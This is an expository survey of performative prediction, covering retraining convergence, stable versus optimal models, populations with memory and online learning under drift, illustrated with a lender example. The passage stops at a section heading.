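# Performative prediction over time: populations with memory, reinforcement learning and several learners

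## What happens when a deployed model changes its own future data?

A prediction is performative when deploying the model changes the data that its owner later uses to judge and retrain it. Traffic forecasts redirect drivers, recommendations shape what people watch, and credit scores alter how people borrow. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized this effect in machine learning, and most later work builds on it.

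A lender that scores loan applicants by their risk of default might train a model on past loans, find that people with many open credit lines default more often, and put a positive weight on that feature. Applicants hear about this and close some accounts before they apply. They look safer but are no more likely to repay, so the model underestimates their risk. The lender sees the errors, retrains on the new applicants and deploys the result, and the applicants adjust again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes another effect in lending, in which a customer with a bad score gets a higher interest rate and the higher rate itself makes default more likely.

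People have responded to scoring rules in this way in a field experiment. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a phone app built to mimic digital credit. The app paid people cash if their phone use made them look like, for example, a high earner. When the experimenters disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. This supports the claim that people change their behavior when a rule gives them a reason to. However, the rewards were not loans, and the experiment did not follow a real lender through years of retraining, so it leaves the effects of retraining on the changed behavior to theory.

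### From one model to the next

The model's parameters, θ, are here the weights on an applicant's features, and a data point, z, is an applicant's features together with whether they defaulted. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying θ. Perdomo and colleagues simulate a lender, starting from the credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants can alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. They shift those features from x to x − εθ, where ε scales the shift, so the ones the model weights most heavily change most.

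The number ε in that formula is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. In general, sensitivity is the smallest ε for which

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

holds for every pair of models. W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, nobody reacts and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

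The lender also needs a loss ℓ(z; θ), a penalty for the error that model θ makes on data point z. Two properties of the loss matter here:

- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to θ can change. If a data point moves by one unit, the gradient changes by at most β, and the original theorem asks for the same bound when θ moves.
- Strong convexity, m, is a minimum amount of upward curvature in θ. Formally, ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (m/2)‖θ − θ′‖² for all θ, θ′ and z. (Many papers write γ for m.)

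Let R(θ, φ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. In repeated retraining, also called repeated risk minimisation, each new model θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimises R(θ, θₜ). The lender fits its new model to the applicants that its last model brought in, as if the new model would not change the applicant pool.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single model, from any starting point, whenever the feedback strength

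ρ = εβ/m

is below 1. The reason is that retraining is then a contraction. Two models a distance d apart produce data at most εd apart, which changes the gradient of the average loss by at most βεd, and curvature of at least m means that such a change can move the best-fitting model by at most βεd/m = ρd. So each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by ρ or less.

The speed depends a good deal on ρ. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds are enough to cut the initial distance by a factor of 1,000. At ρ = 0.9, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 66 rounds, or more than sixteen years for a lender that retrains every quarter.

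A one-parameter example shows what happens at the boundary. Let the loss be (y − θ)² and let the outcome be y = 1 + εθ. For this loss β = m, so ρ = ε, and retraining simply replaces θ by 1 + εθ. Starting from 0:

| ε | Successive models | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2, reached in the limit |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | none |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 7, … | −1, but retraining runs away from it |

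So the threshold cannot be improved for the whole class of problems the theorem covers. The curvature requirement cannot be dropped either. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a loss that is linear in θ, where retraining flips between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

For a particular problem, though, the condition can be much stricter than necessary. In the lender simulation, only one of the tested sensitivities, ε = 0.01, satisfied it, but retraining also converged within a few rounds at other small values and diverged only when ε was large. If ρ is above 1, then, retraining is not guaranteed to converge, but it may still do so.

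At that point, even a cleverer procedure than retraining is unlikely to work efficiently in general. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a task for which nobody expects an efficient algorithm. The lender can lower ρ by penalising large weights, which raises m, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a heavy enough penalty may remove the equilibria worth finding.

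### Stable and optimal models

The limit of retraining is a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data its own deployment produces. In symbols, θ is stable if it minimises R(·, θ). A lender with a stable model can collect fresh data, refit, and get the same model back.

A performatively optimal model minimises the performative risk PR(θ) = R(θ, θ), which is a model's risk on the data that result from deploying it. No stable model has a lower performative risk, but an optimal model need not be stable, because another model may fit the resulting data better.

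Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin example that translates directly into loans. Suppose half the applicants have steady incomes (X = 1) and half do not (X = −1). The model predicts repayment with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, where the last term reflects the influence of the score, because a good score brings a cheaper loan, which is easier to repay. With squared loss, each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching a stable value of 0.25. At that value, the model correctly predicts that 75% of steady earners will repay, and its average squared error is 0.1875.

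The optimal value is θ = 1/3, with an error of about 0.1833. This model predicts 83% repayment among steady earners when the real figure is 77%, so it is worse calibrated than the stable one. Its error is still lower because more extreme scores push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Part of the reduction in error comes from the other group, whose repayment rate drops from 25% to 23%, and the loss function does not penalize that drop.

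Convergence on its own is poor evidence that a system is performing well, because a stable model can be far from optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/m of each other. This bound is reassuring when L is small but may be uninformative when L is large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. Let the data point be z = 0.75θ and the loss −θz + θ²/2, with θ between −1 and 1. Here β = m = 1, so ρ = 0.75 and the theorem applies. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the models converge to 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. If the learner starts at θ = 1, its loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and continues to rise towards 0. The same thing happens in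 their example for any ρ between ½ and 1.

### What ordinary retraining ignores

The gradient of the performative risk shows where the gap comes from. Since θ enters R(θ, θ) twice, the gradient has two terms, which Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write out separately:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ) dz

The expectation is over data drawn from D(θ), which has density p(z; θ), and both gradients are with respect to θ. The direct term, on the left, measures how the loss would change if the lender adjusted its model and the applicants stayed the same. The influence term, on the right, measures how the loss would change if the applicants reacted to a new model while the lender kept scoring them with the old one.

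Ordinary retraining uses the direct term and ignores the influence term. In the loan example, the direct term at the stable model is 0, so retraining stops there. The influence term there is −0.1, so a slightly larger θ would still reduce the loss. At the optimal model the two terms are 0.133 and −0.133, and they cancel.

One practical reason to leave out the influence term is that it depends on how applicants would behave under a model that nobody has deployed, whereas the lender can compute the direct term from records it already holds. Izzo and colleagues estimate the influence term by comparing data from several recent deployments, assuming that the data follow a distribution of known form. Another reason for caution about including the term is that a model can achieve a low loss either by learning the current population or by steering the population to where prediction is easier, as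 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey *Performative Prediction*. A learner that follows the full gradient does both, and the two effects cannot be distinguished from the loss alone.

### A loop with no stable model

So far a stable model has nearly always existed, even where retraining could not reach it, but some problems have none. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates a small example from the 2020 paper. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the outcome is 0 if the deployed θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise. The best fit equals the outcome, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 without end. No θ is stable, because deploying any θ above ½ makes 0 the best fit, and deploying any other makes 1 the best fit.

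Every model deployed in this cycle has a loss of 1, the maximum possible. The optimal model, θ = ½, has a loss of ¼, but retraining would immediately replace it with a different model.

The squared loss is smooth and strongly convex, so the problem is the distribution map. The outcome jumps at ½, so no finite ε can bound its rate of change there. Economists had identified the same condition long before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

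Jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold receive extra help, and the actual graduation rate is discontinuous at that threshold. A lender that approves everyone above a certain score creates a similar edge. (If the learner may choose at random among several models, a stable mixture can exist where no single stable model does.)

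### Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a learner works out how to act from the rewards it receives. The standard model of a world that responds to its actions is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the state. The learner usually seeks a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

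Kehrenberg and colleagues treat performative prediction as a special case of reinforcement learning. The action is the model that the lender deploys, the distribution map gives the transition, and the reward is the negative of the risk, since lower risk is better. It is a special case because the next state depends only on the action. The population reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, so the lender gains nothing by accepting a bad quarter now to prepare for a better one later.

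### What the basic model leaves out

Real applicants' data depends partly on their past actions. Someone who closed accounts last year to improve their score under the old model still has fewer accounts this year, regardless of how the new model scores them. Modeling this requires a transition map, which gives the next data distribution as a function of the current distribution and the deployed model.

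The distribution map is also fixed over time, so deploying the same θ in a boom and in a recession has to produce the same applicants, and people cannot get better at working out the scoring rule. The map also leaves out other lenders, although an applicant who changes their finances to suit one bank brings the same finances to the next.

Finally, the theory assumes that the lender sees a complete data point for everyone in D(θ). In practice, the lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this problem, known as selective labels, with the feedback loop described here, so the model affects both how applicants behave and whose outcomes the lender sees.

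## Does retraining settle when the population remembers past models?

Under a distribution map, a lender that deploys the same model twice gets the same distribution of applicants both times. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) instead studied a stateful setting, where the data depend on past models as well as the current one. Retraining can still converge there, but sometimes only under a stricter condition, because the effects of successive models can build up.

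### The transition map

Brown and colleagues replace D(θ) with a transition map, written Tr(d; θ), where d is the current distribution of applicants. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The lender deploys θₜ.
2. The applicants move from dₜ₋₁ to dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).
3. The lender bears the loss of θₜ on dₜ, and fits θₜ₊₁ to dₜ.

The lender does not know the map, which is deterministic and does not change over time. If Tr ignores d, this is the memoryless model.

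One of the paper's three examples of such maps describes news that reaches some groups later than others. The population consists of k groups of equal size that respond to a model θ in the same way, D(θ), but at different times. Group 1 responds to the current model, group 2 to the previous one, and group k to the model from k − 1 rounds ago.

Another is geometric decay:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

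Kehrenberg and colleagues interpret δ, a number between 0 and 1, as the share of applicants who respond in any one round, while the rest stay as they were. If the lender keeps one model in place, the weight of the original population is multiplied by 1 − δ each round. At δ = 0.2, that weight falls below 1% after 21 rounds, which is more than five years if each round lasts a quarter.

The same pattern can arise when everyone adjusts a little at a time. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) considers spammers who face one penalty for departing from the message they want to send and another for changing the message they currently use. With quadratic penalties, each spammer moves a fraction δ of the remaining distance towards their eventual response each round, so the average message follows the geometric decay formula.

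The remaining example uses Markov transitions. Each model θ has a matrix of probabilities for moving between types of applicant, and multiplying the current distribution by that matrix gives the next one. Suppose that under some model, 30% of applicants with high debt move to low debt each round, while 10% of those with low debt move to high debt. Starting from an even split, the low-debt share goes from 50% to 60% to 66% and approaches 75%. A different model would have different probabilities and a different limit.

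*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies a special case in which the population is a mixture of fixed groups, and each group's share changes with the model's accuracy on that group.

### Stable pairs

To limit how strongly the population can react, Brown and colleagues assume joint sensitivity. A transition map is ε-jointly sensitive if

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

for all distributions and models. So the same number ε bounds two things, namely how much of a difference between two populations survives into the next round and how much a difference between two models adds to it.

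If ε is below 1 and the lender keeps deploying θ, the distance between any two starting populations shrinks to at most ε times its previous value each round. They all converge to the same distribution, D∞(θ), which deploying θ again does not change. If ε is 1 or more, the population may never settle, even if the model stays the same. For example, an outcome that moves from d to 1 − d each round can alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

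What retraining looks for is a stable pair, which consists of a distribution d and a model θ such that

- d = Tr(d; θ), so the applicants have finished responding to the model, and
- θ minimises the average loss on d, so the lender has no reason to change it.

The definition needs both parts because a model can be the best fit for today's applicants while they are still adjusting to it. A different model will then fit next quarter's data best.

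### When retraining converges

Brown and colleagues proved that retraining every round converges to a unique stable pair, from any starting point, if the loss is β-smooth and m-strongly convex and

ε(1 + β/m) < 1.

The proof follows one round of retraining from two different starting pairs, each made up of a distribution and a model. Let s be the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions plus the distance between the two models. By joint sensitivity, the new distributions are at most εs apart. The models that best fit them are then at most (β/m)εs apart, by the same argument as in the memoryless case. The total distance between the new pairs is therefore at most ε(1 + β/m)s. If ε(1 + β/m) is below 1, every round shrinks the distance by at least this factor, so the pairs approach a common limit.

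With ρ = εβ/m as before, the condition is ρ + ε < 1, whereas the memoryless theorem requires only ρ < 1. Since β cannot be smaller than m, the new condition never holds when ε is ½ or more.

These results assume that the lender observes the whole distribution. If the lender has only a finite sample, the paper's guarantee requires 2ε(1 + β/m) to be below 1 and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features.

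### An example where memory makes the difference

Brown and colleagues show with a one-number example that the condition cannot be relaxed in general. The loss is (y − θ)², for which β = m, and the outcome y takes a single value d that evolves as

Tr(d; θ) = 1 + εd + εθ.

The best fit to an outcome is the outcome itself, so retraining sets each new model equal to the last d. The two ε terms then combine, so each model θ leads to 1 + 2εθ. The table compares this with the memoryless version, in which θ leads to 1 + εθ. Both versions start from 1.

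| ε | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1, 1.4, 1.56, … towards 1.67 | 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95, … towards 5 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1.6, 1.96, … towards 2.5 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, … without limit |

At ε = 0.6, the memoryless condition holds because ρ = 0.6, but the models still grow. Each step is 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the model reaches 225 after 20 retrainings.

To see why, suppose the lender raises θ by 1 and keeps it there. The outcome rises by 0.6 in the first round, another 0.36 in the second, 0.216 in the third, and so on, because 60% of the earlier rise carries over each round and adds to the fresh response. The total rise is 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. A lender that measured its influence over a single round would find a sensitivity of 0.6 and conclude that retraining was safe, but the long-run sensitivity is 1.5.

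The same holds as an upper bound for any jointly sensitive map with ε below 1. Applying the definition to two fixed-point distributions gives

W₁(D∞(θ), D∞(θ′)) ≤ ε W₁(D∞(θ), D∞(θ′)) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

and moving the first term on the right to the left gives a long-run sensitivity of at most ε/(1 − ε).

### Waiting before retraining

The lender can try to avoid the problem with delayed retraining, keeping each model in place until the applicants have nearly settled and only then fitting a new one. The lender therefore always trains on data from a distribution close to D∞(θ), so the applicants' memory of earlier models has little effect on the training data.

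However, D∞ is itself a distribution map, with sensitivity up to ε/(1 − ε), so the memoryless theorem requires

(ε/(1 − ε)) · (β/m) < 1.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − ε and rearranging gives ε(1 + β/m) < 1, the same condition that guarantees convergence when retraining every round. Waiting therefore doesn't widen the range in which convergence is guaranteed. In the example with ε = 0.6, a lender that waits for the outcome to settle goes from 1 to 4 to 8.5 to 15.25, and each retraining makes a bigger jump than without the wait.

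Brown and colleagues' theorem for delayed retraining requires (ε/(1 − ε))(β/m) to be below ½, which is stricter by a factor of 2. Their lender waits for a finite number of rounds, so it trains on data that have not quite settled, and the factor comes from how the proof handles this error. It disappears in the ideal case where the lender waits until nothing changes.

Waiting longer between retraining runs reduces the number needed. In the example with ε = 0.4, a lender that retrains every round needs 31 runs over 31 rounds to cut its initial distance from the stable model by a factor of 1,000. If it instead waits five rounds each time, by which point 99% of the adjustment has happened, it needs only 18 runs, but these take 90 rounds. If each round is a quarter, the first schedule takes about 8 years and the second more than 22. I expect few lenders would prefer the second schedule unless training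 is very expensive compared with using a worse model.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends delayed retraining to reinforcement learning, where the bound on the number of retrainings is again lower with delayed retraining.

### Memory that only slows the response

Using one ε for both kinds of dependence keeps the theorem simple, but it hides an important distinction. Suppose instead that a difference between populations carries over by a factor of at most a, and a difference between models adds at most b per unit. The same algebra as before gives a long-run sensitivity of b/(1 − a), and retraining converges if

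a + bβ/m < 1.

Setting a = b = ε recovers the theorem. Izzo and colleagues estimate a matrix version of b/(1 − a) from recent deployments, so the learner can work out its long-run effect without waiting for the population to settle.

Under geometric decay, a = 1 − δ and b = δε, where ε is the sensitivity of the underlying map D, so the long-run sensitivity is δε/δ = ε. Memory does not amplify the long-run sensitivity because the applicants eventually arrive at D(θ), as they would without memory. The convergence condition is also ρ < 1 again.

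Memory slows convergence. In the worst case, each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − δ(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2 that factor is 0.9, so a thousandfold reduction takes 66 rounds, compared with 10 for a population that responds immediately. The theorem with a single ε gives no guarantee here, because it would need an ε of at least 0.8.

Retraining, with or without delay, also converges for late-responding groups whenever ρ is below 1. Their transition map is not jointly sensitive for any ε below 1, so Brown and colleagues proved this result separately. Each new model is the best fit to an average of responses to the last k models, so its distance from the stable model is at most ρ times the average distance of those k models.

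With three groups and ρ = 0.5, this bound falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 21 rounds if the lender retrains every round. If the lender instead waits three rounds each time for all the groups to catch up, it needs only ten retrainings for the same reduction, but they take 30 rounds.

So whether memory threatens convergence depends on whether old responses add to new ones or merely postpone them. An applicant who takes a year to close some accounts is an example of postponement. An applicant whose cheap loan last year left them with savings, which make them a better risk this year regardless of the new model, is closer to the example that grows without limit. (When a population moves against the model, memory can even help, by damping oscillations.)

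### The best model to keep

When the population has memory, a model's loss depends on which models were deployed before it, so it is no longer obvious what "optimal" should mean. Brown and colleagues define the long-run loss of a model θ as its loss on D∞(θ), the population that results from deploying θ forever. The long-run optimal model minimises this loss.

They show that every stable model lies within

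2Lε/(m(1 − ε))

of every long-run optimal model, where L again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The argument balances two effects. If the two models are a distance r apart, the optimal one must do worse than the stable one on the stable model's own data, by at least (m/2)r². To be optimal overall it has to make up for this by producing easier data, but the data can reduce its loss by at most Lrε/(1 − ε). Comparing the two amounts gives the bound.

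The bound without memory was 2Lε/m, so memory loosens it by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.67 at ε = 0.4 and 10 at ε = 0.9.

A small change to the earlier loan example shows how the actual gap can grow. The model still predicts repayment with probability ½ + θX, where X again marks a steady income, but the true probability is now ½ + qX, with

qₜ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ + 0.2qₜ₋₁.

Without the last term, this is the earlier example, where the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is 1/3. The last term adds a fifth of the previous round's q. If the lender keeps θ fixed, q settles at 0.25 + 0.25θ, which makes the stable model θ = 1/3 and the long-run optimal model θ = 1/2. Their average squared errors are 0.139 and 0.125, a difference of 0.014, compared with 0.004 in the memoryless version. The optimal model is also badly calibrated, as it predicts that every steady earner will repay when 87.5% of them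 do.

Memory makes that optimum harder to find because, as Izzo and colleagues point out, deploying a model once does not reveal its long-run loss. In the loan example, a lender that switches from the stable model to θ = ½ sees an error of 0.133 in the first round, since the applicants have only begun to respond. If the lender could try every θ for one round, starting from the stable state each time, it would pick 0.44 rather than the true optimum.

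The extra loss from using the stable model instead of the long-run optimum depends on the problem. In a spam-filtering simulation by Izzo and colleagues, where spammers adapted gradually, retraining by gradient steps converged to a stable model whose loss was about 10% higher than the optimum's.

Long-run optimality also leaves out the losses incurred before the population settles. A lender that cares about the first few years might do better with a sequence of different models than with the best permanent one. Izzo and colleagues note that minimising the total loss over time is a Markov decision process, with the population as its state.

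### A simulated lender with late-responding groups

Brown and colleagues tested retraining with and without delay by adding memory to the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues. They made three groups from identical copies of 18,357 credit records, so the groups differed only in how quickly they heard about a new model. Once informed, applicants adjusted their features by the same rule as in the original simulation, but whether they defaulted did not change. The lender used logistic regression and either retrained every round or waited three rounds before each retraining. Simulations ran for 300 rounds at ε = 1, 25 and 75.

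The delayed schedule converged in fewer retraining runs at ε = 1 and 25, but retraining every round took fewer rounds to converge at every setting tested. The theory predicts this trade-off.

At the two lower values of ε, both schedules reached high accuracy long before the models stopped changing, and they performed about equally well. At ε = 75, accuracy rose much more slowly when retraining was delayed, because the lender kept each bad model in use for longer. A lender that mainly cares about accuracy may have little reason to wait for full convergence, at least if its applicants respond as these did.

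Brown and colleagues also used the simulation to test whether better-informed groups gained an advantage, comparing the share of each group that the model classed as unlikely to default at ε = 25. Over the first ten rounds combined, the best-informed group received 2.37% more of these favorable predictions than the worst-informed group when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. After that, the groups converged to the same rate.

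Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting would be fairer because it lets the slower groups catch up before the lender retrains. The difference between 2.37% and 2.09% fits this conjecture, but they saw no clear advantage for either schedule. I think it is more interesting that a gap appeared at all. The groups began with identical records and default outcomes, so the faster group's advantage came entirely from earlier access to information.

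Repeating the simulation ten times with randomly resampled groups gave similar results, except that retraining every round converged more slowly in some runs at ε = 75. The simulations assumed a rule for how applicants respond, so they do not test whether real applicants follow it.

### Whether the conditions hold in practice

A lender can choose its loss function, so it knows β and m. It knows much less about the transition map. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed, deterministic transition map exists, let alone to measure its sensitivity. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly to past data or to the current model.

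Collecting the evidence would be difficult even without memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had built a distribution map from real deployments. Each deployment shows the response to only one model, people may take years to adjust, and deploying models just to study their effects on people could be unethical. Memory adds to the work because the lender would also have to observe how the same model affects several different starting populations.

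Farina and Perdomo give a weaker guarantee that allows the data to depend on the history of models in any way. It concerns the average loss over a whole sequence of models and does not imply that the sequence settles.

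## How can a learner keep up with data that both react and drift?

In the model of Brown and colleagues, the transition map is fixed and the lender sees the whole population, so its own models account for every change in the data. A real lender sees a few applicants at a time, and a recession raises their default rates whichever model the lender uses. The lender has to decide from limited evidence how far to change its model. If it wants the optimal model, not just a stable one, it also has to work out how much of the change in the data it caused.

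### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose the outcome in round t is yₜ = cₜ + εθₜ, where cₜ changes for outside reasons. A lender that starts from θ = 0 and retrains every round sees outcomes of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. These outcomes fit perfectly if c is always 1 and people react with ε = 0.5. They fit just as well if nobody reacts and cₜ itself rose through those four values. Any other ε also fits, given a suitable sequence of cₜ.

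The two explanations imply different outcomes under a different model. If the lender went back to θ = 0, the outcome would return to 1 under the first explanation and stay near 2 under the second. More data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right unless the lender assumes something about cₜ. Retraining undermines one such assumption, that outside changes are unrelated to the lender's model, because each new model depends on past outcomes and therefore on past values of cₜ.

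An experiment can separate the reaction from the drift. If the lender deploys θ to a random half of its applicants and θ′ to the other half in the same round, the outcomes differ by ε(θ − θ′), because cₜ cancels. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) suggests a split of this kind for one of its algorithms. The split works only if the halves do not influence each other, and some lenders may not be free to score similar people differently.

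A learner that aims only for a stable model does not need the experiment. Its updates use the direct term of the gradient, which it can compute from current data regardless of why the data changed. It still needs some information about ε because the guarantees below depend on ρ.

### Updating after each sample or after many

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, studied a lender that sees one applicant at a time and has no outside drift to deal with. Under greedy deployment, it updates and redeploys after every applicant:

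θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ∇ℓ(zₖ; θₖ), with zₖ drawn from D(θₖ).

Here ηₖ is the step size. If the model is a distance r from the stable one, the curvature of the loss pulls it back with a force of at least mr, while the applicants' reaction pushes it away with at most εβr. The net pull is at least (m − εβ)r, or m(1 − ρ)r, so feedback acts like a reduction in curvature.

The step size in their theorem is

ηₖ = 1 / ((m − εβ)k + 8K²/(m − εβ)),

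where K measures how quickly the gradients become more variable as the model moves away from the best fit. With ρ below 1, the expected squared distance to the stable model then falls in proportion to 1/k, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on fixed data. The constant is worse, since for large k the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ)². A lender with ρ = 0.5 needs about four times as many samples as one without feedback, and a lender with ρ = 0.9 needs about 100 times as many.

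Small steps do not remove the need for ρ < 1. In the earlier example with outcome 1 + 2θ, the stable model is θ = −1. From any θ above −1, each gradient step increases θ, so smaller steps only slow the lender's move away from the stable model.

Under lazy deployment, the lender keeps θₖ in place while it takes n(k) gradient steps on fresh samples from D(θₖ), and deploys only the final result. With enough steps, this approximates full retraining. If n(k) grows like kʳ, the squared distance falls roughly like 1/kʳ, where k now counts deployments. The step size for the j-th step between deployments, 1/(mj + 8K²/m), does not depend on ε, so the lender can set it without knowing ε.

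The choice between greedy and lazy deployment depends on whether samples or deployments are harder to obtain. To cut the squared error by a factor of 100, greedy deployment needs about 100 times as many samples and deployments. Lazy deployment with r = 2 needs only 10 times as many deployments but about 1,000 times as many samples. A larger r reduces both multiples, at least in this asymptotic comparison.

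Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compared greedy and lazy deployment in simulations. When they estimated the mean of a normal distribution that shifted with the estimate, greedy deployment did better under weak feedback and lazy deployment did better under strong feedback. They found the same pattern in the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues. Greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, inside the range the theory covers, and lazy deployment did clearly better at ε = 100, far outside it. For ε = 100, they dropped ε from the greedy step-size formula, which makes no sense when εβ exceeds m, and tuned the initial steps by hand.

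### Samples from people who are still adjusting

Both schemes assume that applicants respond fully as soon as a model appears. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, let each sample depend on the one before it:

zₖ₊₁ is drawn from P(· | zₖ, θₖ), and θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ₊₁∇ℓ(zₖ₊₁; θₖ).

For a fixed model, the samples form a Markov chain whose distribution settles to D(θ). In each round of the main example, a random subset of applicants hears about the current model, and each improves their features a little. The lender then sees one applicant at random. The gradient is biased because it is computed from people who have not finished adjusting.

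The lender could remove nearly all the bias by waiting before each update. Under geometric decay with δ = 0.2, about 11% of the old distribution remains after 10 rounds (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) and about 1% after 21. If each round is a week, 100 updates with a 21-week wait between them take about 40 years.

Li and Wai proved that it does not have to wait. With small steps the model changes slowly, so the applicants are never far behind it, and the bias shrinks along with the steps. Their theorem requires ρ < 1, where ε is the sensitivity of the settled distribution D(θ). The chain must also change smoothly with the model, and the step sizes must satisfy two kinds of condition:

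- They never increase, and they do not shrink too fast: ηₖ₋₁/ηₖ ≤ 1 + ηₖ(m − εβ)/4.
- They stay below (m − εβ)/(2β²) and below further limits, some of which tighten as the chain takes longer to settle.

The expected squared distance to the stable model is then at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with every step, and the second is Cηₖ, where C is larger for noisier gradients and slower chains. Step sizes proportional to 1/k give an error proportional to 1/k, the same rate as when applicants respond at once. A constant step size leaves an error proportional to that size.

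In Li and Wai's credit simulation, all the methods they compared reached the same stable model, and convergence took slightly longer when applicants adjusted more slowly. The simulated sensitivity was small (ε = 0.01), so the simulation gives little evidence about the effect of slow adjustment under strong feedback.

### Tracking a moving stable model

When the data also drift for reasons unrelated to the deployed model, the stable model moves, so no sequence of models can settle on it permanently. In *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2021) replace D(θ) with a map Dₜ(θ) that changes over time. The learner takes a gradient step on current data and, if the result falls outside the set of allowed models, replaces it with the nearest allowed model.

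Let φ be the most that the stable model moves in a round, and ξ the average size of the error in the estimated gradient. The learner's distance eₜ from the current stable model satisfies, on average,

eₜ₊₁ ≤ λeₜ + φ + ηξ, where λ = max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηβ|) + ηεβ.

If ρ < 1, any step size below 2/(β(1 + ε)) makes λ less than 1, and the distance eventually stays below about (φ + ηξ)/(1 − λ). (The paper also gives an interval of step sizes meant to guarantee a chosen λ, but its lower end has m + εβ in the denominator where the inequality in the proof gives m − εβ.) For small steps 1 − λ is ηm(1 − ρ), so the remaining error is

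φ/(ηm(1 − ρ)) + ξ/(m(1 − ρ)).

Feedback therefore makes a learner lag further behind. It also makes the target move faster, as the example yₜ = cₜ + εθₜ shows. Suppose c rises by 0.01 each round and the lender retrains fully every time. The stable model is cₜ/(1 − ε), so it rises by 0.01/(1 − ε) per round, and the lender's model settles 0.01/(1 − ε)² behind it. This gap is 0.01 without feedback, 0.04 at ε = 0.5 and 1 at ε = 0.9. The prediction error grows less, reaching 0.1 at ε = 0.9, because the outcome moves part of the way with the lender's model.

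Wood and colleagues tested their method on a simulated fleet of electric vehicles that buys power at ten charging stations, where higher demand raises the price. The simulation used real Californian prices at five-minute intervals, but the experimenters chose how prices react to demand. The tracking error rose and fell with the theoretical bound, which was looser when the learner had only samples.

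The set of allowed models may also change as people react. A lender might have to keep its average default rate under a limit, and that rate depends on who applies. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization*, handle linear constraints of this kind by projecting the model onto the set of allowed models as that set changes. This keeps the learner within the constraints throughout, which an earlier method based on dual ascent does not ensure.

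### Choosing the step size under drift

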